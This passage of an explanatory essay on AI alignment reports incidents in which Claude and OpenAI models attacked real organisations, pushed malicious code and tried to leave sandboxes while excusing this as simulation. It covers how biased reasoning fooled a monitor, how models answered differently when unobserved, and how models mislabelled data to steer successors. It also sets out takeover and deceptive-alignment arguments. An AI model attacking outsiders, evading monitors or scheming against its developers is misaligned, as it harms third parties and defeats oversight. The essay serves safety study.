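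The model's answers also changed as the task went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, though it had gathered more evidence that the internet was real.

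Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the British incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave that the software maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than weaker Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

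Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training but reported two possible contributors. The first looks much like a shortcut. Many training tasks use mock websites, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by noting that the site was simulated. If the model learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, that assumption would have been correct in training but wrong on the open internet. This explanation is tentative, because the behaviour became less common as training went on.

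The second is a fix that Anthropic developed but left out of the released Mythos 5. Its researchers had built a few training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. They trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released that version and now calls this a mistake.

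Checking whether a fix does harm elsewhere is normally good practice, but here a doubtful harm outweighed a benefit that the tests were too crude to detect. Anthropic later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

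### Replaying the attacks

Both organisations tested what would have stopped Mythos 5. Järviniemi's team used a feature of long tasks called compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of a transcript that has grown too long. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and proceeded as follows:

1. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
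2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI model simulating the responses from the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

With about four statements of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. Claude 4 had shown a similar gap between its answers and its actions.

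Explicit orders worked much better than facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs, which is still alarming but down from all 25.

Anthropic found a similar pattern with Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company in 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm message from the user cut it to zero.

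One of Anthropic's results seems to conflict with AISI's. A single line stating that a host was on the public internet and not a replica stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line's position may explain the difference, because the line was in the most recent output, while AISI's statements were in a long summary. Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the task's scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

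These replays began partway through a task, some of them before the model had done any harm, so they don't measure how often a model would begin such an attack from scratch. They are still discouraging for safety in unfamiliar situations, because although a recent and explicit instruction usually worked, developers can give one only for a danger they have foreseen.

### The repairs

The quickest fixes were to the tests themselves. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also hardened its test environments and built monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen.

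A model's biased reasoning can also weaken a monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

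Changes to the models are harder to assess. The table gives results for five Claude models on three simulated tests. For the first column, Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The other two columns come from Anthropic. Its hacking exercise counted any severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Its sandbox test used ordinary software and data work.

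| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | not tested | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on all three tests. They did no better than the older Opus 4.6 in the hacking exercise, so some of the improvement there reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact percentages, because the AI that ran these tests tried to provoke misconduct.

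Anthropic has one piece of evidence that the improvement is general. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest average scores for biased reasoning of the 11 models it tested, about 1.7 and 1.6 on the ten-point scale. This is a good result by the standard of held-out failures, because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents and so could not have tuned its earlier training to the new test.

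By contrast, OpenAI's newer models did worse than its older ones. In the British scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack, and seldom about harm, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead.

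### Two readings of the improvement

Newer Claude models may behave better because Anthropic's training has improved them, or because they are better at noticing tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, a later model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the supply-chain scenarios, Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models in that study raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives much of the credit to training, while Järviniemi's team says it can't confidently separate the two explanations.

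Evaluation awareness creates a distribution shift between test and use. A test may closely copy a real job but still contain small signs that it is artificial, such as messages that seem AI-written. If a model behaves well partly because of those signs, it is relying on a spurious cue, like an image classifier that uses a water background to identify a waterbird. The model passes tests that contain the signs, but its score is weak evidence of how it will behave without them.

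Some arithmetic shows how much information a test can lose. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Its measured rate of misconduct is then

measured rate = *a* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when not suspicious)

If a model often suspects that it is being tested, a low rate of misbehavior can't rule out a much higher rate in real use. A hypothetical model that suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3.1% could misbehave in anywhere from 0% to 78% of the runs where it isn't suspicious. The top of that range is unlikely, because it assumes that the model never misbehaved when it was suspicious. A model that considers the possibility of a test may also dismiss it. The range is much narrower for a model that is rarely suspicious. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs and misbehaves in 39%, its rate when not suspicious must be between 38% and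 40%.

Looking only at the unsuspicious runs would help a little. But with 96% of runs excluded, a test with 100 runs would leave only four, and those might be unusual in other ways.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between suspecting an alignment test, which generally led models not to attack, and suspecting that the surroundings are simulated, which could make an attack seem harmless. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise with severe harm, the model reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. In 89% of the British scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in reality.

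### Measuring the effect of suspicion

The most direct evidence for the optimistic reading is still Leike's report that Opus 4.5 became less suspicious of being tested and behaved better after his team removed a dataset. If suspicion had been preventing a lot of misconduct, reducing that suspicion should have made the model behave worse. This is useful evidence about Opus 4.5, but removing a dataset can change more than one trait. It also doesn't settle the question for a model that considers whether it is being tested in nearly every run.

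Replays of real incidents are less artificial than invented scenarios. When Anthropic put newer models in Mythos 5's place just as it was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5.1 held back on the next turn about 85% of the time and Opus 5 every time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 hardly ever held back. Models can also suspect a test even when the transcript is real. The newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in the British replays, and Järviniemi's team thinks this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test.

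Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 answered differently depending on whether it had reason to think anyone was watching. When a question about harm came with a note that the test's operators wouldn't read the answer, the model admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%. The experiment measured the model's statements, not its actions, but it shows that an apparent audience can affect the answers auditors rely on.

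Developers could compare these results with how often models suspect a test in real use. If a model was equally suspicious in both settings, suspicion alone would not make its test results misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found a model stating it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal coding traffic. That figure can't be compared directly with the 96%, because it concerns a different company's model and a different kind of suspicion, but a gap that large between testing and real use would be a serious problem for testing.

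All these measurements of suspicion depend heavily on models writing their suspicion down. UK AISI's December report found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. So if models state suspicion less often in the future, they could be noticing fewer tests or only mentioning them less.

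## Whether lessons from survivable failures carry over to fatal ones

People survived all the failures from CoinRun to Mythos 5, so developers could study them and try again. The failures that worry researchers most would leave nobody able to do so. Applying lessons from the first group to the second means extrapolating twice, from image classifiers to alignment behaviour, and from AI systems too weak to overpower people to systems that could.

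### Whether image classifiers are a fair comparison

Classifiers and language models both learn from limited examples that fit several rules. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. One day somebody leaves a vase there. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so no training method could find the right answer from those data alone. Plaut applies the same reasoning to an AI that behaves well only while people supervise it, because moving from supervised to unsupervised use is also a distribution shift.

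This proves that good behaviour in training can't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but not that the behaviour will be bad, because a system's response to an ambiguous case also depends on what it learned earlier. A robot that has learned only about coffee has no basis for avoiding damage to people's things, but one run by a language model has learned from a great deal of text about people who were upset when somebody broke theirs.

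Language models can also usually state the right norm, which no CoinRun agent could do. They therefore have the relevant concepts, but those concepts may not control what they do. Claude 4 gave good answers about ethics and still resorted to blackmail. The model that assigned crews to voyages kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it. The Waterbirds networks had a similar problem, because they could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Since they could already recognise the birds, retraining one layer corrected most of the errors. A model's ability to state a norm is therefore a good reason to expect its failures to be easy to fix, but only weak evidence that it needs no fixing.

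Broad pretraining gives a model concepts that later repairs can use. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in other languages and in programming. The essay explains that a pretrained model already has the concept of following instructions, so it needs little data to start acting on it. Anthropic's repair fits this account, since training on a small set of advice conversations nearly ended misbehaviour on tests that looked very different.

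These results show that repairs to language models can reach much further than most repairs to classifiers did. How much further is less clear, because CLIP also seemed to generalise to drawings until researchers removed the drawings from its training data. Human writing covers blackmail and betrayal thoroughly, so a dilemma can be new to a model's safety training and still be familiar from that writing. But nobody has written from experience about having the powers of a very advanced AI. The essay's example is an AI that could replace people with puppets that praise it, an option it never had in training.

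The comparison with classifiers may even be too favourable to language models in one respect. A language model may behave better when its input looks like a test, whereas a classifier doesn't get better at recognising a sketch because a researcher is testing it.

The classifier record is therefore good evidence that a system can score well while following the wrong rule, but poor evidence of how often language models will do so or how long their repairs will take. The 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment* takes a similarly mixed view. It argues that several older worries don't apply to language models, but its guess is that researchers have done only 10–20% of the work.

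### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main argument would stand even if nobody had ever built an image classifier. He and Nate Soares set it out in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" means the period when AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" means the period when it could. The argument runs roughly as follows:

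1. Developers can safely test their methods only Before, when they can survive a failure.
2. The methods must also work After, when a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.
3. The two periods differ in a way that tests can't fully reproduce, because only After does an AI see a real opportunity to take over.
4. Complicated systems often fail when they first operate in fundamentally new conditions, unless their designers understand them very well.
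5. Nobody understands AI systems that well, so developers should expect to fail on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a co-worker before making him dictator of a country. He could first be made mock dictator of his town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his restraint there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to use a simulation to convince an AI that it has real power. But to know whether this had worked, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and they couldn't test that theory beforehand on an AI with real power.

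A common reply is that AI improves gradually. In a comment on an essay by Boaz Barak, Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress doesn't remove the need to generalise from Before, when failures are survivable, to After, when they are fatal. He is right, since every test still happens Before. But gradual progress could make each step small, so the danger depends on how sharply an AI's behaviour changes when failures stop being survivable.

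A simple calculation shows how it could change sharply while ability rises smoothly. Suppose an AI wants to take over, gains G if it succeeds and loses L if people catch it. With a chance of success p, an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L/(G + L)

If L is four times G, the AI does nothing until p passes 80%, so it would behave perfectly in tests at 20%, 50% and 79%. If L is only a quarter of G, perhaps because developers are about to replace the AI anyway, it makes its attempt once p passes 20%. An attempt at that point would fail about four times in five, and people would get a warning.

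The calculation assumes an AI that already wants to take over and can judge its chances. An AI with flawed habits but no hidden plan does not have this reason to change its behavior suddenly. Step 3 is therefore most worrying for a system that deceives its developers. The argument needs separate evidence that such systems are likely.

The fourth step has some support, because first repairs have often fallen short. KataGo's first defence stopped the original ring attack but not a retrained one, and Anthropic's first training on dilemmas left most of the misbehaviour in place. A later attempt did better in both cases, but developers would not get another attempt After.

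Yudkowsky has illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In his example, 24 things change between Before and After. Developers see early signs of 12 changes and recreate six more in the laboratory, but they do not anticipate the last six. Two-thirds of their solutions still work after the unexpected changes and a third fail, which he considers fatal.

Whether a safeguard's failure would be fatal depends on how the safeguards work together. If three safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving, people have about a 30% chance of staying safe when they need all three and about a 96% chance when any one is enough. The 96% figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which may be unrealistic because a model that learned to hide its reasoning could defeat several monitors at once.

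### Repairs that hide problems

Testing may also become less informative before anyone reaches the critical try, as John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time.

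Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, has the same flaw. People systematically overlook some mistakes, so training favours those mistakes. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive.

The number of warning signs can fall faster than the number of faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults that auditors catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. Training after each audit removes every fault the auditors caught and adds no new ones.

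| Audit | Faults in the model | Faults the auditors catch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 18 |
| Third | 82 | 9 |

Between the first audit and the third, warnings fall by 91% but faults fall by only 59%. Nearly all the remaining faults are the kind auditors usually miss. The model has still improved, but iteration becomes harmful if developers trust the falling warnings and give the model more power than is safe given the remaining faults, or if training turns visible faults into hidden ones, as the executive's scheme did.

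Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can happen, since it almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but still misbehaved in situations far from its training data. Researchers discovered this because they had other tests that the training had not targeted. The remedy for Wentworth's problem is thus to keep some ways of checking models out of their training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company tries not to reward or penalise what its models write in their private reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He adds that the company can rely on this less and less as models improve.

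Wentworth's other worry is that developers may not know what to look for. He imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm appeared only after decades of widespread use.

He also considers whether his argument proves too much, since organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology. That is a fair answer about extinction, but it also means the historical examples show only that warnings can disappear before the problems do, not how likely a fatal outcome is.

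### What developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts the first critical try but rejects a stronger conclusion that people often draw from it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he distinguishes two claims:

- Developers must succeed on the first critical try.
- Developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

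He agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, and he complains that Yudkowsky often switches between them. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding a network's internal workings that nobody can yet meet. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can provide plenty of information but doubts that enough of it will still apply when it matters.

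Christiano also answers the worry that the most dangerous failures will stay hidden. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might behave well only to deceive its developers, which would conceal its other faults. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them, and that if they fail to solve it, the other problems hardly matter because people die anyway.

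He also argues that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to train a weak AI and hope that the training holds in a vastly stronger one. Since that training constantly rewards impressive results, it should also weed out systems that conceal their abilities. This makes an AI less likely to suddenly reveal hidden abilities, but one that shows all its abilities could still hide its goals.

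He compares this to animal breeding. He thinks that if people carefully bred humans for friendliness, the friendliness would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour, and might break down only at abilities far beyond those of people today. That is encouraging for early AI systems, but much less so for the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

Christiano concedes that failures in most fields force engineers to solve a problem before they can sell a useful product, whereas companies can probably build valuable AI without solving alignment. As a result, he writes, "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late." He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically. His reply to Yudkowsky therefore establishes that useful experiments are possible, but leaves open whether anyone will do enough of them in time.

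### Crossing the distance in small steps

The September 2025 essay that mentions the puppets also contains a plan for avoiding one large jump. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that each generation of AI should align a slightly more capable successor:

1. Developers train an AI on research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months, while they can still check whether it follows instructions.
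2. They ask it to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
3. They ask that system to build one that they can trust with work in other fields, such as diplomacy.
4. The process continues until an AI can safely have very broad powers.

It is not obvious how an AI limited to 12-month tasks could supervise one that does 24-month tasks. The essay suggests having many copies of the weaker AI work together to grade the stronger one. The weaker AI could also ask the stronger one questions whose answers it knows but withholds, such as forecasts of events that have already happened.

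The essay replies to Yudkowsky that no generation faces an extreme shift, because AI puts more work into oversight as its abilities grow. The first system only has to follow instructions on research tasks much like the ones in its training, rather than be trustworthy as a dictator. This small success would help produce a more obedient successor. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", meaning that partial alignment tends to lead to better alignment.

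The obvious objection is that small errors may add up. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives ten handovers is 82%. After 34 it is about 50%. This calculation treats every loss as permanent, but a later generation might repair some of what it inherits. A slightly better model is

error in the next generation = r × error in this generation + s

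Here r is the share of an inherited error that survives each handover, and s is the new error that each handover adds. If half of every inherited error survives, the total never exceeds 2s. If all of it survives, the total reaches 20s after 20 generations. If each generation makes inherited errors 20% worse, the total reaches about 187s over the same period. Saying that a basin exists roughly means that r is below 1.

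Nobody has measured r for handovers between AI systems with little human help. Successive Claude models have improved on several tests, but people designed and checked the repairs. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is more relevant and much less encouraging, because Claude models gave wrong labels, apparently to influence what future models would learn. The researchers caught this because they knew the correct labels, but in later generations of the proposed process perhaps nobody will know them.

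A commenter on the essay also objects that the plan requires a trustworthy AI to begin with. Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks at the time, so building an AI that people could trust with a year of research would already solve much of the alignment problem. Alignment research is also harder to check than code. The commenter recalls a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the people judging it couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to write alignment plans that only look convincing.

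The essay concedes that the process could fail if the first capable research systems are already scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. It mainly argues that near-certainty of disaster is unjustified, and it considers any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90% compatible with the book's arguments. The compounding objection doesn't restore near-certainty, since nobody knows the error rates, but it does show that the whole process can be unsafe even if each step is small.

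### Barak's exchange with Yudkowsky

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also defends gradual progress, but he relies more on failures that everyone can see. In his essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he argued that AI systems wouldn't turn from helpful assistants into destroyers of the world overnight. He expected accidents and harmful outcomes well before any failure that could kill everyone, which would give people more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky's comment about the gap between Before and After was a response to this essay.

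Later in the same discussion, in reply to another commenter, Barak described the task as a series of problems in which developers use what they learned from earlier ones to solve the next. In this view, they never have to jump from stopping a chatbot giving out drug recipes to stopping an AI taking over the world. As companies give AI longer and more responsible work, new failures should appear at each stage.

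Barak returns to Bob, the mock dictator. In his version there are many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and slowly rise to run towns and provinces. For Yudkowsky's story to come true, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day they ruled the world. Barak finds that very unlikely, because they would have to make mistakes at everything except hiding their intentions. If people fail, he expects them to have "had many shots and missed them all."

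A commenter gave an example in which the Bobs could stay hidden. Suppose AI systems above some ability level X can reliably conceal their scheming and are willing to wait for one another, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, although their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Those weaker schemers might also differ in important ways from the ones that know how to hide. Barak doubts that an AI would care only about taking over the world and identify with its successors enough to wait for them. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations and become visible along the way.

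The events of 2026 partly support his view. Less than a year after this exchange, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations. People survived, investigated and changed how they trained and tested their models. But the Claude models in the four cases Anthropic studied did not try to hide what they were doing, so these incidents don't test the commenter's scenario. KataGo shows that even a system that isn't trying to hide anything can have a serious weakness that users don't find for years.

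Barak agrees with Yudkowsky that AI may become so deeply embedded in infrastructure that sudden malicious action by all the systems together could cause extinction, and that people might explain away a series of growing failures. They mainly disagree about whether the last survivable failures will resemble the first fatal one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. In Barak's favour, similar training methods will probably produce similar faults in neighbouring generations of AI. But if an AI changes its behaviour because it can finally win, there may be no final warning before the fatal failure.

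### What researchers at the AI companies expect

Pachocki writes that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." As AI systems become smarter, people use them in situations less like their training, and nobody can be sure that the values the systems learned will carry over. He sees a weakness in each of the two main ways of training those values.

Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people but crossed others they should have respected. The other method builds on the good conduct described in a model's original training text. Pachocki thinks enough further training on very hard goals can distort those values, until the model reasons its way to whatever helps it succeed. This resembles what researchers found in Mythos 5,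 whose bad arguments were all for continuing the attack.

He doesn't expect a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks being able to test alignment methods experimentally is arguably more important than the methods themselves. His own essay shows how hard such tests are to interpret. He calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the British supply-chain tests Astra tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Sol did. Both findings can be true, since they may concern different kinds of conduct and Astra often stated that the test results were fake. Still, a company that judges a model overall can miss a situation in which the model has become worse.

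Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most models were fairly well aligned when he wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he worried because developers had met only the easy versions of the main difficulties. People could still read what a model had done and decide whether it was wrong. They could also find badly behaved models fairly easily, because those models wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved in made-up scenarios. Leike similarly concedes that researchers are still working on an easy version of the problem.

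The danger that worries Hubinger most comes from training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does. He reasons as follows:

1. Such training rewards an AI for acquiring resources and influence, because these help with almost any long-term goal.
2. With enough of it, developers are likely to create an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own.
3. Most such systems would pretend to share their developers' goals, so that training doesn't change them.
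4. Training that rewards only results can't correct an AI that pretends successfully.

In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he wrote that developers had hardly begun to encounter it. The steps are plausible but uncertain, and the third has the least support from experience with today's models. However, Hubinger argues that good behaviour today is weak evidence about the effects of a kind of training that companies had not yet done on a large scale.

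He has also argued that the critical try could come earlier than people expect. If developers were using a misaligned model to design its successor, the model wouldn't have to be strong enough to take over the world. It could make the successor loyal to itself and leave the takeover to that more capable system. The small-steps plan would then pass the fault from one model to the next.

Hubinger suggests that researchers practise detecting and repairing misalignment in "model organisms" before they face a model whose alignment they can't judge. They deliberately make these models misaligned, so they know what a good test should find. Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberately planted cue, served a similar purpose for classifiers. It led to effective repairs, but they were less reliable when the data contained a second cue. A method that works on planted misalignment could likewise be less reliable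 on misalignment that arises by itself.

Barak was somewhat more hopeful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), where he writes that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following people's intentions, rather than from one clever idea.

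Barak thought the most important good news was that models did not scheme or collude very much, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He warns that if this changed, even measuring alignment would be hard. His confidence in repeated experiments therefore depends, like the rest of the optimistic case, on failures staying visible.

These three researchers all want AI to help with alignment research, but none would leave the problem to it. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher while keeping people involved in each round of improvement. Hubinger thinks people must keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because otherwise they wouldn't know what to ask the AI to do. Barak expects useful help but no "magic bullet", and points out that companies will keep giving AI more important work in the meantime.

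### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut accepts that AI systems will meet situations in which their training gives the wrong answer or none. Plaut wants a system to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe, instead of having to generalise correctly every time. People would then have to supervise only the actions about which the system was unsure.

The mathematical case for this begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. This very simple version of the first critical try shows that no amount of skill at learning from mistakes is enough when the first mistake can't be undone.

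The result changes if the agent can ask a mentor who knows the right action. Plaut and his colleagues proved that such an agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Both the number of questions and the total reward the agent loses grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask about 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

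The proof assumes that knowledge from one situation carries over to similar ones and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which real systems can't do. Plaut's group tested the idea on CoinRun with a moved coin, where the agent could ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent had no strongly preferred action worked better, as did asking with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability method worked because agents that missed the coin stayed in the level longer and so eventually asked. It would be useless if going the wrong way killed the agent at once.

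The results from language models are more promising. Plaut's group tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. The group also ran 12 models as agents on 144 tasks and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the instructions may have helped just by reminding the models about safety, even if quitting hadn't been an option.

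To protect people in a truly dangerous situation, the proposal needs four things:

- **The system must notice that the situation is unfamiliar.** Mythos 5 could recognise signs that its targets were real when researchers asked, but it rarely did so during the attack.
- **Someone must be available who knows the answer.** Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets him see distant places. He has no cheap way to tell which is right, and people may be in his position when they supervise an AI that knows far more than they do.
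- **There must be a safe way to wait.** An agent in a hacking test can simply stop, but a car in traffic or a system that runs a power grid may do harm by stopping.
- **The system must want to cooperate.** Plaut accepts that a misaligned AI would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his method as part of training, to produce an AI that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. It is not a way to catch an AI that already has other plans.

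Asking a person may not be enough, even when the system is cooperative and the question is easy. In Waymo's school bus incident of 12 January 2026, the car stopped and sent a question, but the person who replied gave the wrong answer.
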